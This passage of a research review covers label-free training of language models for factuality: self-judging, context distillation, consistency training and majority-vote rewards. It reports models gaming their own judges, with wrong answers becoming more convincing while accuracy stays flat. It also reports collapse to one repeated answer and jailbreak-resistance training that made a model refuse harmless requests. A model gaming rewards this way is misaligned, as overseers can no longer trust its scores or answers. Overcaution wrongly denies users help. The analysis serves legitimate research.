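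People agree on the answers to most of these questions. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis cannot separate the truth from what humans say, and a judge of misconceptions has to tell the two apart.

### Training for factuality

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) used the confidence of the language model Llama-1 to train both Llama-1 and its successor, Llama-2, each with 7 billion parameters. For biographies, they sampled ten texts about each person. GPT-3.5 split the texts into single claims and turned each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" Llama-1 answered each question 20 times, and its confidence was the proportion of those answers that gave the most common response. The researchers then used DPO to train the models to prefer texts with higher average confidence.

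In *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024) used P(True) instead, which makes their method closer to Greenblatt's. They used GPT-3.5 to extract the claims from longer texts. Some of their results come from a stronger variant whose judge they had trained on tens of thousands of questions with known answers, so only the variant without this extra training is relevant to this section.

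| Study, model and task | Correct claims per answer | False claims per answer | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues, Llama-2, biographies | 12.2 → 11.3 | 5.2 → 2.1 | 70% → 85% |
| Tian and colleagues, Llama-1, biographies | 13.8 → 10.6 | 12.2 → 2.9 | 57% → 78% |
| Tian and colleagues, Llama-2, medical questions | 11.8 → 11.4 | 6.8 → 4.8 | 64% → 70% |
| Tian and colleagues, Llama-1, medical questions | 10.8 → 12.3 | 6.3 → 6.9 | 63% → 64% |
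| Zhang and colleagues, Llama-2, biographies | 8.8 → 8.5 | 12.7 → 11.2 | 41% → 43% |

Llama-2's biographies lost 60% of their false claims but only 7% of their correct ones. Llama-1 trained on its own confidence, and its biographies lost 76% of their false claims and 23% of their correct ones. These are real improvements, because a model that just wrote less would lose true and false claims at similar rates. But they don't necessarily mean that the models corrected their errors. As Tian and colleagues describe the score, a claim gets full marks whenever the 20 new answers agree with one another, even if the claim differs from them. The training therefore rewards a model for including details on which Llama-1's answers are consistent and leaving out the rest.

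Tian and colleagues also ranked the texts by how well Wikipedia supported them. Llama-2 then made 2.0 false claims per biography, about as few as with Llama-1's confidence scores, but it made more correct claims, 17.1 per biography.

The results on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, are less encouraging. Zhang and colleagues' label-free training raised Llama-2's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 29% to 43%. But when the model wrote its own answers, the share that were truthful fell from 50% to 45%, while the share that were informative rose from 88% to 95%. The model seems to have become more willing to answer without becoming more reliable. The older Llama model did improve, from 30% truthful answers to 43%.

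The quality of the judge may explain some of this. Zhang and colleagues measured how often the judge gave a correct answer a higher P(True) than an incorrect one, where guessing would score 50%. Llama-2 scored 80% on commonsense questions but only 51% on TruthfulQA, so it was barely better than guessing on the questions people would most like to use it for. The model was small and is now old, and a current model might do much better.

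### Do the gains carry over to new questions?

Tian and colleagues tested their models on people and medical conditions that did not appear in training, so the gains in the table do not come only from memorised answers. But each model faced the same kind of task in training and testing. Zhang and colleagues also took their training prompts from the benchmarks they tested on.

In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) trained models to give a first answer, ask themselves a checking question, compare the two results and then either answer or abstain. Across several models, this reduced the rate of factual hallucinations by 9.7 to 53.3%, while recall fell by 0.4 to 5.7%. Training on questions from a single source also helped on other datasets. Because the models learned from worked examples of the procedure, the result is stronger evidence for training a model to check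 itself than for rewarding it based on its own verdicts.

A model's skill at assessing itself transfers only partly to other kinds of questions. In another experiment, Kadavath and colleagues used known answers to train a model to predict which questions it would get right. After training on trivia, it ranked a trivia question it could answer above one it could not 86% of the time. This fell to 62% on GSM8K and 61% on the missing words. Guessing would again give 50%. A judge that works well on trivia may therefore work poorly elsewhere, even if it was trained with labels.

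### Style and self-preference

The odds formula shows how easily a model could adapt its style to the judge, as Greenblatt expected. Suppose the judge accepts encyclopedic answers 80% of the time and chatty ones 50% of the time, whether or not they are true. If the model starts with equal numbers of each, two rounds of training raise the encyclopedic share to 72% and the overall acceptance rate from 65% to 72%. The share of true answers stays the same.

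Real training does change style. Tian and colleagues noticed that their models wrote in simpler, more direct sentences and told fewer stories. In Song and colleagues' experiments, some of the accuracy gained in the first round came from learning to put the answer in the required format. That part of the gain disappeared when they accepted a correct answer in any format.

LLM judges also have known biases. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) lists studies in which the order, length or sentiment of answers affected the verdict. It also describes self-preference, in which a judge favours its own outputs over those of other models. When Song and colleagues asked models to score their own answers from 1 to 10, every model gave 10 most often.

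The size of self-preference varies widely. In *UDA* (2025), which compared judges on a set of difficult requests called ArenaHard, it ranged from −38% to +90%, so some models rated their own answers lower than other judges did. It is also hard to measure. As *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out, a model may prefer its own text simply because the text is better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) explores reducing self-preference through the style of the responses and the data used in post-training.

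In the judge loop, a model's general preference for its own answers may matter less than it seems. All the candidates come from the same model, so if the judge's acceptance rates are all too high by the same factor, that factor cancels out of the odds. The damage comes from the judge favouring some of the model's answers over others. *UDA* suggests that a judge may favour styles to which it assigns high probability. If so, it will tend to approve whatever the model already writes most often, and a common misconception could gain from both its frequency and its familiarity.

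### When the answers adapt to the judge

The best results come from tasks whose answers are easy to check. *RLSR* (2025) used self-judgment to train models on Countdown puzzles, which ask for a calculation that reaches a target number, and on integration problems from a university competition. The models did nearly as well as those trained with a formal checker. The judge can check a Countdown answer by doing the arithmetic and an integration answer by differentiating it. The paper still names reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task, as an open problem.

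*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows that the loop can fail badly. Models from the Qwen3 family answered GSM8K problems, judged their own answers, and were trained with DPO to produce more of the accepted ones. They had to answer without writing out their reasoning, which kept their accuracy low. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%.

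At the start, the judge accepted about 96% of the correct answers and 65% of the wrong ones, so 28% of the accepted answers were correct, compared with 21% of all answers. The odds formula applies to each question separately, though, and when nearly all of the answers to a question are wrong, the judge mostly chooses among wrong answers. Training then favours the most convincing of these. This would explain how training with a judge that is better than chance overall can leave accuracy unchanged.

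Freezing the judge would not have prevented the failure. When Zhou scored the wrong answers with the original judge, the share it accepted still rose from 65% to 89%, and from 44% to 93% for the model with 8 billion parameters. The answers had changed in substance as well as style. The newly accepted errors were shorter and tidy, but their arithmetic was wrong. Judges from other model families also accepted more of the wrong answers, and 55% of them passed a panel that required a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma model to agree.

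As a control, Zhou repeated the training with a reward for matching the known answer. Accuracy rose by about 3 points and the judge's acceptance rate tracked it, so the inflation came from the judge's verdicts, not the training method. The small gain suggests that, without written reasoning, the model had few correct answers to learn from.

The gap between the acceptance rate and the accuracy can never exceed the share of wrong answers, so a model that is usually right has few wrong answers for its judge to accept. When Zhou let the 4-billion-parameter model reason in writing, its accuracy started at 84% and the gap after training was about 9 points. On TruthfulQA, where 89% of its answers were truthful from the start, the acceptance rate stayed slightly below the share of truthful answers. That result is reassuring for TruthfulQA, but it is weak evidence about questions the model usually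 gets wrong.

A better judge helps, though the evidence is thin. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) compared 12 pairings of a judge with a model in training. Judges better at telling correct answers from wrong ones tended to end up accepting fewer errors, with a rank correlation of −0.69. With so few pairings, the correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.94 to −0.14, and the study could not establish what determines how early the problem begins.

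Zhou found a more effective remedy, which was to make the judge commit to its own answer before judging the proposed one. The judge then accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 72% when the prompt told it to recompute the solution while looking at the proposed one. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself, so its rate of false approvals cannot exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% on these problems. Zhou also used such a judge as the reward during training, and it kept rejecting the wrong answers.

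This protection is strong in arithmetic, where a model that reasons step by step is usually right and its mistakes vary. It would be much weaker against a misconception the model learned from its training text. The judge would first write down the familiar false answer, then accept the proposed answer because the two agree.

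## Can a model learn from its own better-prompted answers?

A model can be more truthful under one prompt than under another, as GPT-3 was on TruthfulQA. A developer can therefore collect answers under a prompt that makes the model more reliable, then train the model to give the same answers under an ordinary or misleading prompt. This removes the need for a judge, but someone has to decide which prompt is better.

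### Context distillation

Context distillation, as researchers call this method, uses two copies of a model. The teacher sees the question together with some helpful context. The student sees the question alone, or with something misleading, and training changes only the student. The usual loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions of answers:

D = Σ P(y) ln [P(y) / Q(y)]

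Here P(y) is the probability that the teacher gives answer y, Q(y) is the student's probability, and the sum runs over all possible answers. Suppose the teacher gives the true answer about broken mirrors 80% of the time and the student 40%, and both otherwise repeat the superstition. The loss is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.6), or 0.33 nats. Training stops when the student also gives the true answer 80% of the time, because the loss is then zero, whereas the judge loop keeps multiplying the odds. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) points out that the original model with its prompt is therefore the theoretical upper limit. If the context made the teacher truthful only 10% of the time, the same loss would pull the student down to 10%.

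Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic introduced the method in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. Their context was a 4,600-word prompt of 14 invented conversations with an assistant, which two of the researchers had written without much planning. Training on the KL loss worked better than fine-tuning on the conversations themselves. But they had doubts about how much prompts could achieve, because a model might only learn to imitate something in its training text. It could sound honest and still falsely imply that it can book a flight.

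*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes the procedure in more detail. The researchers placed the prompt before a mixture of pre-training text and questions with top-rated answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They ran a base model with 52 billion parameters on this text and stored its 50 most probable continuations at each position, with their probabilities. They then trained models of all sizes to match those probabilities without the prompt. The smaller models therefore learned from a larger one, and Stack Exchange users had already voted on half the material.

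In a newer version, the student writes the answers and the teacher supplies its own probabilities at each step. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the loss as the average of D(Q‖P) over the positions in the student's answer. This reverses the order of the two distributions, so the loss mainly penalises text that the student writes but the teacher rarely would. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, report better accuracy than earlier methods on mathematics, text-based games and specialised tasks. These gains show that the technique works, but they are weak evidence about its effect on popular misconceptions.

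### A helpful prompt as the teacher

Greenblatt's version uses the model's answers to a helpful prompt to train its responses to a harmful one. He suggested either matching the two sets of answers token by token (a token is a word or part of a word) or using the differences between them to improve a judge. He described this as a weak form of amplification and distillation, in which a more elaborate procedure improves the answers and training then builds the improvement into the model.

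The TruthfulQA results suggest that a student matching its teacher perfectly would go from 12.5% truthful answers under the harmful prompt to 58%, but largely by becoming non-committal, as GPT-3 did.

Experiments on jailbreaks come close to this setting. A jailbreak is a prompt, such as a role-play scenario, that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) collected requests that a model refused when asked plainly but answered when they were placed in a jailbreak. They then trained the model to refuse both versions. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate of jailbreaks on one test fell from 68% to 3%. But the model also became overcautious, answering 73% of a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, down from 98%. A model trained to resist misleading prompts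 might similarly become too reluctant to answer ordinary questions.

### A neutral question as the teacher

Models often adopt the user's stated opinion, a tendency known as sycophancy. Chua and colleagues introduced bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), in which the model first answers a neutral question. The developer then adds a user's opinion to the question and trains the model to give the same answer. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) writes the loss as −Σ ln Q(y), where y is the neutral answer and the sum runs over the altered prompts. Averaged over many sampled answers, this loss equals the KL divergence plus a constant, so BCT is a form of context distillation in which the better context is the question without the user's opinion.

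Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied BCT to five models. In the training questions, the user favoured a wrong answer. They tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, with and without a user suggesting a wrong answer.

| Model | Avoided the user's wrong answer | Accuracy with no suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 49% → 62% | 61% → 62% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70% → 80% | 77% → 79% |
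| Gemma 3 4B | 62% → 74% | 66% → 66% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68% → 80% | 81% → 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% → 89% | 90% → 89% |

Every model became harder to mislead, though the gain was small for Gemini, which was already fairly resistant. A variant that matches the model's internal activations instead of its answers reduced sycophancy about equally well. Training on fresh answers from the model itself also worked better than training on old ones. When the researchers trained Gemini on answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo, a much older model, its accuracy fell from 90% to 66%.

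Accuracy on neutral questions hardly changed. This is to be expected, because Irpan and colleagues used the model's own answers to those questions as training targets, whether or not the answers were correct. So if the model's answer to a neutral question repeats a myth, BCT trains it to keep repeating the myth even when a user disagrees.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested this weakness in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They trained two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with four consistency methods on the same 1,213 questions. In 239 of them, the user suggested the correct answer. When asked neutrally, Gemma got 144 of those 239 wrong, so BCT trained it to reject the correct answer to these questions.

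Training reduced the models' tendency to follow correct suggestions by 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as their tendency to follow wrong ones, excluding one case in which training barely worked. Ignoring a user's unsupported opinion may still be reasonable, but the models had not learned to tell when the user was right. The researchers also tried choosing the training answers according to whether the suggestion was correct, which requires labels, but this mostly weakened the effect.

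The training's effect also depended on where the suggestion appeared. All the training suggestions came before the question, and when Gupta and colleagues moved the suggestion to the end of the prompt, two of the methods removed less than a tenth of the harmful influence. Rate matching, a newer method, rewards a model for giving the suggested answer about as often as it would without the suggestion. It worked better with Llama and depended much less on position. Part of the apparent gain with Gemma came from the model choosing option D on 54% of neutral questions, which makes the model look resistant to any suggestion of A, B or C.

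Training a model on its own answers to neutral questions also works poorly if the model misbehaves under every version of the prompt. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested models that researchers had deliberately given various faults. Consistency training reduced some of the less stable faults, such as exploiting flaws in a reward, but made sycophancy worse. The faults were artificial, so the result may not carry over to ordinary models, but it is a good reason to test the model's neutral-question answers before training on them.

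### Retrieved passages as the teacher

A teacher given relevant passages may have information the student lacks. Greenblatt proposed training a judge without passages to give the verdicts it would give with them. The same idea works for the answering model, and several systems use a form of it. In *Privacy-Preserving Reasoning with Knowledge-Distilled Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025), the teacher receives a document and a question. The student receives placeholders instead of the document, along with a small set of extra weights computed from the document. Training brings the student's internal states and predictions closer to the teacher's. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) leaves the original model unchanged and trains a separate memory that adjusts the model's predictions when the passages are absent.

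This version can give a model new information, but that information comes from whoever wrote the passages and may be wrong. A model may lose a superstition by learning from an encyclopedia or pick one up from a collection of folklore.

It is also unclear how well the student absorbs what the teacher reads. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) trained the language model Llama-2-7B to behave as if certain new facts were still in its prompt. After learning ten facts this way, the model correctly answered only 4.4% of questions that required combining a new fact with other knowledge. In another test, it learned the names of celebrities' parents. It could name the parent 57% of the time when given the child, but could name the child only 7% of the time when given the parent. The paper tested this method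 only as a comparison for the one it proposed, and the model is old, so better results may be possible.

This kind of training may also teach a model to make things up. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) used a stronger model, which had the correct answers and handbook passages, to write explanations for a student model. The paper notes that these explanations may assert facts that are missing from what the student sees. If the student doesn't know those facts either, it may learn to state details confidently without any basis, much as a base model invents birthdays. The paper's method is not self-supervised, but the same problem applies to self-supervised versions.

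### Training on what follows from the model's own statements

Akyürek and colleagues' own method, deductive closure training, uses logical relations between statements to decide what the model should learn:

1. The model writes some "seed" statements.
2. It writes further statements that each seed implies or contradicts.
3. It estimates the probability that each statement is true.
4. A program finds the most probable set of true/false labels that obeys the logical relations.
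5. The developer fine-tunes the model on the statements labeled true. For fact-checking, the model can also learn to call the others false.

Suppose a model gives the mirror superstition a 60% probability of being true. It also gives 30% to an implication, that people who break mirrors have more accidents afterwards, and 80% to a contradiction, that breaking a mirror has no effect on later events. If the superstition is true, the implication must be true and the contradiction false, so the score is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.036. If the superstition is false, the other two claims can each be true or false, and the best score comes from labeling the implication false and the contradiction true, which gives 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.224. The program therefore labels the superstition false, even though the model gave it a 60% probability of being true.

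A more superstitious model might give 80% to the implication and 20% to the contradiction. The scores are then 0.384 for true and 0.256 for false, so the method still labels the superstition true. The method can correct an isolated error by comparing it with the model's other beliefs, but not an error that those beliefs support. Related statements can also lead the method to reject a seed the model thought probably true, but not to accept one it thought probably false, because a false seed places no constraints on them.

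Akyürek and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B on CREAK, a collection of true and false claims about people, places and other subjects. With a few examples in its prompt, the model classified 71.7% of the claims correctly. Deductive closure training on 586 generated statements raised this to 83.5%. But training only on seeds the model had judged likely to be true gave 80.0%, so most of the gain may not need the logical step. That step mattered more when the training data included implications and contradictions, where removing it lowered accuracy to 77.5%.

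They also used 250 pairs of similar claims, one true and one false, such as that the actress Zendaya was raised in the US and that she was raised in Scotland. The share of pairs in which the model called both claims true fell from 34% to 19%, and its accuracy rose from 63% to 73%. However, the reported figures imply that the share in which it called both false rose from about 18% to 28%, so the model contradicted itself less often partly because it rejected more claims.

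The paper also gives conditions under which a simplified version of the method is guaranteed to improve the answer to a question. Let p be the model's current chance of answering correctly, and let p* be its minimum chance of answering a related seed question correctly. Improvement is guaranteed if seeing a correct related answer raises the model's accuracy, on average, to at least p/p*. If p is 40% and p* is 80%, a correct related answer must raise accuracy to at least 50%. Correct seeds alone then contribute 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, matching the original accuracy, and any correct answers after an incorrect seed add to that. But if p* is only 30%, accuracy would have to reach 133%, so the guarantee cannot apply. The researchers assume that a model usually answers common questions correctly, and cite TruthfulQA as a possible exception.

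The method can also spread falsehoods. In another experiment, the researchers gave the model made-up facts and fixed their labels as true. With ten such facts, the model correctly answered 30% of questions about their consequences, compared with 0.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. The technique is useful when the new facts are real updates, but Akyürek and colleagues warn that it could also make a model better at producing consistent misinformation.

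### Should consistency be a training objective?

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should train for consistency directly. Ordinary training scores one answer at a time, so it can miss inconsistencies between answers. For example, a model may agree with one user that the flavouring MSG is safe and with another that it is harmful. Each answer may look reasonable alone, but together they show that the model is agreeing with whatever each user believes.

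They propose a function φ that compares answers to related inputs. It equals 0 if the answers obey a stated relation and −1 if they do not. Training then maximises

L + λ E[φ]

where L is an ordinary training objective, E[φ] is the average consistency score and λ sets its importance. The relation might be that a user's opinion makes no difference, or that contradictory claims are not both true. Pres and colleagues show that many existing methods, including deductive closure training, fit this framework. They also argue that it is easier to recognise a conflict between two answers than to write a correct answer.

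Measuring consistency is useful because it can reveal errors without an answer key. If a model gives conflicting answers to two versions of a question in 30% of cases, at least one answer in each of those pairs is wrong, so at least 15% of all its answers are wrong.

The argument is weaker for training. Suppose that a model tells the truth with probability a when a question is neutral and b when the user believes a myth, and that every other answer is the myth. The chance that its two answers agree is

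A = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

The slope of A is 2b − 1 with respect to a, and 2a − 1 with respect to b. If a is 60% and b is 10%, the first slope is negative, so training makes the neutral answer less truthful. In this simple case, gradual training on agreement alone leads both answers to the truth if a and b add up to more than 100%, and to the myth if they add up to less. Here they add up to 70%, so both answers end at the myth. Either outcome gets a perfect consistency score. BCT avoids this by keeping the neutral answer fixed, which would raise b to 60%, but only because the developer has decided in advance that the neutral answer is better.

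Pres and colleagues recognise part of the problem. They mention "degenerate fixed points", such as a model that avoids contradictions by giving overly cautious answers. They suggest also rewarding helpfulness and specific answers, or limiting how far the model can drift. That would discourage empty answers, but a myth can be just as specific as the truth. They also accept that some forms of consistency need outside information. For instance, checking whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right requires known answers.

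A broader set of relations might help, since a false belief would have more chances to conflict with something else the model believes. The mirror example shows how this could work. But the paper reports no experiments testing this, and widespread misconceptions often come with supporting beliefs.

### What people still supply

All these methods replace many separate judgments with a few general choices. This saves a lot of work, but a bad choice can affect every answer.

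| Teacher | What the model supplies | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful prompt | Answers under that prompt | The prompt and the decision to trust it |
| Neutral question | Answers without the user's opinion | The decision that the opinion is irrelevant |
| Retrieved passages | Answers based on the passages | The passages and the decision to trust their source |
| Deductive closure | Statements, relations and probabilities | The logical rules and the prompts for applying them |

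Some experiments also use labels in less obvious ways. Akyürek and colleagues call one version of their method fully unsupervised, but the model estimates probabilities after seeing a few statements already labeled true or false. Irpan and colleagues needed the correct answers to have imaginary users suggest wrong ones, and they also used known answers to select the best training settings. A developer without an answer key could have the imaginary users suggest options at random, but with four options about a quarter of the suggestions would be correct, and the model would learn to ignore those too.

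## Does agreement among a model's answers make them true?

Another way to train without labels is majority voting, which treats a model's most common answer to a question as correct. The developer only needs a way to tell when two answers match, not a judge, a better prompt or a logical rule. The method has worked well on mathematics problems, at least for a while. But agreement only shows which answer a model tends to give, and that answer can be false, as when a model consistently repeats a superstition.

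### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose a model answers a question N times. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the chance that most of the answers are correct, if each is correct with probability p independently of the others:

P = Σ C(N, k) p^k (1 − p)^(N − k)

The sum runs over every k larger than N/2, and C(N, k) is the number of ways to pick k answers out of N. As N grows, P approaches 100% if p is above 50% and 0% if p is below 50%. With nine answers, a model that is right 70% of the time has a correct majority 90% of the time, while a model that is right 30% of the time has a correct majority 10% of the time.

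Suppose a test has 60 questions that a model gets right 70% of the time and 40 that it gets right 30% of the time. Training then makes the model always give its majority answer to each question.

| | Accuracy on the 60 questions | Accuracy on the 40 questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, before training | 70% | 30% | 54% |
| Vote of nine answers, before training | 90% | 10% | 58% |
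| One answer, after training | 100% | 0% | 60% |

Training raises accuracy by 6 points, but taking a vote among the untrained model's answers would have raised it by 4. The trained model also gets 40 questions wrong every time. Before training, its answers to those questions varied, which would at least have been a warning. If the test had 40 easier questions and 60 harder ones, the same training would lower accuracy from 46% to 40%.

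For some questions, the formula underestimates how often the vote is right. As Zhao, Kang and colleagues point out in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), the most common answer can win with less than half of the votes. If a model is right 30% of the time and its wrong answers are scattered, the right answer can still win. This often helps in arithmetic, where mistakes vary, but not with superstitions, where most of the wrong answers are the same.

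### Turning votes into rewards

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the vote as a reward. The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the test questions, without seeing the correct answers. The model answers each question 64 times, and the most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. It then trains on 32 of those answers, with a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the pseudo-label and 0 for each that doesn't. The updated model then answers the questions again, so the labels can change during training.

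*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* calculates the effect of this on a single question. Each round of training, if run to its optimum, multiplies the odds of the leading answer by e^(1/β), where β is again the strength of the penalty for moving away from the old model. With β equal to 1, an answer that starts at 60% rises to 80%, 92% and then 97% over three rounds, whether it is true or a superstition. A vote always favours whichever answer is already ahead, whereas in the judge loop the odds depend on which answer the judge prefers.

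Real training takes smaller steps. The paper proves that it still ends with a model that always gives its initial majority answer, as long as that answer remains the most common and each step increases its share. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar result.

### Rewards for confidence

Other methods reward the model's confidence instead of comparing its answers. One measure is entropy, −Σ p ln p, which is high when the model spreads its probability evenly over the possible next words. For two words at 50% each, the entropy is 0.69 nats. At 90% and 10% it is 0.33, so a reward for low entropy would favour the second case.

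Self-certainty is the KL divergence between a uniform distribution over the vocabulary and the model's predictions. With a vocabulary of only two words, it would be 0 if the model gave each word a 50% chance, and 0.51 if it gave one 90% and the other 10%. Zhao and colleagues used self-certainty as the only reward in a method called Intuitor. For each mathematics problem, the model wrote seven solutions, and training made those with above-average self-certainty more likely. The reasoning is that models tend to be less confident on unfamiliar tasks, so more confident solutions should be better.

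*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* shows that, in theory, these rewards have the same limitation as voting, because they also sharpen the model's initial preferences. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) describes label-free rewards in general the same way. A confidence reward also depends on every word of a solution, not just the final answer, so the model has more ways to raise its score without being right more often.

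### How large are the gains?

Zuo and colleagues tested models on AIME 2024 (30 problems from an American mathematics competition), MATH-500 (500 problems of varying difficulty) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). The table gives the accuracy of single answers before and after training on votes.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
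| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |

The gains in mathematics are large, especially for the Qwen models, but gains on science questions are small, and one model got slightly worse. A Mistral model improved from 41% to 51% on MATH-500 but solved no AIME problems after training.

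Some of the improvement may have little to do with reasoning. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 26% on the easiest MATH-500 problems and 22% on the hardest, which suggests that something other than difficulty limited its scores. Training raised these scores to 71% and 39% and cut the average length of its answers to the easiest problems by 73%, so the model may have learned to stop rambling and state an answer.

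Zhao and colleagues compared several rewards on Qwen2.5-3B, which they trained on 7,500 mathematics problems.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench (programming) | MMLU-Pro (many subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 37.7% |
| Answer key | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 40.3% |
| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 39.8% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 37.9% |

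On mathematics, training with the vote worked almost as well as training with the answer key, and self-certainty came close. Self-certainty also improved programming, which the model had not been trained on, but it made almost no difference on MMLU-Pro, the test here that depends most on broad knowledge. A smaller model's GSM8K score rose from 0.2% to 71% with the self-certainty reward. Before training, that model produced repetitive nonsense in response to chat-style prompts, so much of the gain must come from learning to respond coherently.

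### Why can wrong votes help?

Training a model on its own majority votes sometimes makes it more accurate than those votes were at the start. After training on AMC, another set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's single answers were over 20 points more accurate than its initial votes. Training that only moved each answer to its initial majority could not have produced this gain, so the model must have carried something over from one problem to another.

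Zuo and colleagues point out that a reward can be right even when the label is wrong. On AIME 2024, the initial votes of Qwen2.5-Math-7B were right on only 37% of the problems, but 92% of the rewards matched those an answer key would have given. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that most differed from the wrong label and correctly received no reward.

That figure makes the method look better than it is. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers to a problem, and 17 of them are the same. The rewards are right for the other 83, but training makes only the 17 matching answers more likely.

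*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) gives a more convincing explanation. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on batches of 256 problems. For each batch, the training algorithm computes a change to the model's parameters from each problem, then applies the combined change. At typical batch sizes, a problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. In the first batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems. The researchers estimate that the combined update still made a correct answer more likely on 82% of them.

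This works because the errors mostly cancel out. With 100 times as many problems, pulls in a shared direction add up to 100 times as much, but pulls in unrelated directions add up to only 10 times as much, because their total grows with the square root of the number of problems. Wilson and colleagues found that the pulls from wrong votes were 30 to 60 times less aligned than those from correct answers. Across five models, the expected update from votes pointed in the same direction as the update from the answer key, within the margin of error.

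They also corrupted the answer key to see which errors do the most damage. Reversing 20% of the rewards at random made the update smaller but left its expected direction unchanged. When they reversed 20% by a rule, rejecting the longest correct solutions and accepting the shortest wrong ones, the update's cosine similarity with the correct direction fell to 0.29, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means unrelated. At 31% it was −0.13, so training would have pushed the model slightly away from the truth. Krestnikov's pre-training experiments showed a similar contrast between random and consistent errors.

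Wilson and colleagues therefore expect voting to fail on widely held misconceptions, though they did not test it on any. If a model favours the folklore answers about mirrors, black cats and the full moon, those three errors may well reinforce one another. Training could then make the model give superstitious answers more often in general, including on questions where it had previously favoured the true answer.

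Even on mathematics, training with the answer key worked better than training on votes. After 20 training steps, the accuracy of single answers on MATH-500 had risen by 24 points with votes and 26 points with the key. The gap was larger when accuracy was measured by a vote among 64 answers, which rose from 74.7% before training to 77.2% with votes and 84.5% with the key. So training on votes mainly taught the model to give on its first try an answer it could already have reached by voting.

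Training corrected some wrong answers. Of the 66 hardest-level problems where the original majority answer was wrong, 13 had a correct majority answer after training, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce. The model had not trained on these problems.

### Collapse

The early gains often do not last. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, by Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, describes using votes to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three collections of problems. On two of them, the model's best results were about as good as those from training with an answer key. On DAPO, a harder collection of about 17,400 problems, accuracy on separate test problems roughly doubled, reaching its peak after 400 to 600 steps, then fell sharply at about the same time as the reward jumped.

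By then, the model was producing nearly random text followed by the same final answer for every problem. This earns the maximum reward, because if a model answers "5" to everything, all of its answers agree.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) explains why a model would find this solution. A change that shifts all answers the same way, such as a preference for one number, earns reward on every problem at once, while a change that helps with one problem earns reward only on that problem. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. Collapse was also worse with larger training sets and with base models whose predictions were more spread out. In Wilson and colleagues' short run of 20 steps, the model's errors largely cancelled, but they still built up slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

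Tuning does not seem to solve the problem. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* tested five rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base with many different settings, and nearly all the runs eventually got worse. The most stable setting lasted about 1,000 steps. The rewards failed in different ways:

- **Probability of the whole answer:** the model gave very short answers. If each word has a 90% probability, ten words together have 35% and fifty have only 0.5%.
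- **Low entropy:** the model repeated itself, since repeated text is easy to predict.
- **Self-certainty and majority vote:** accuracy declined more slowly, without either of these problems.

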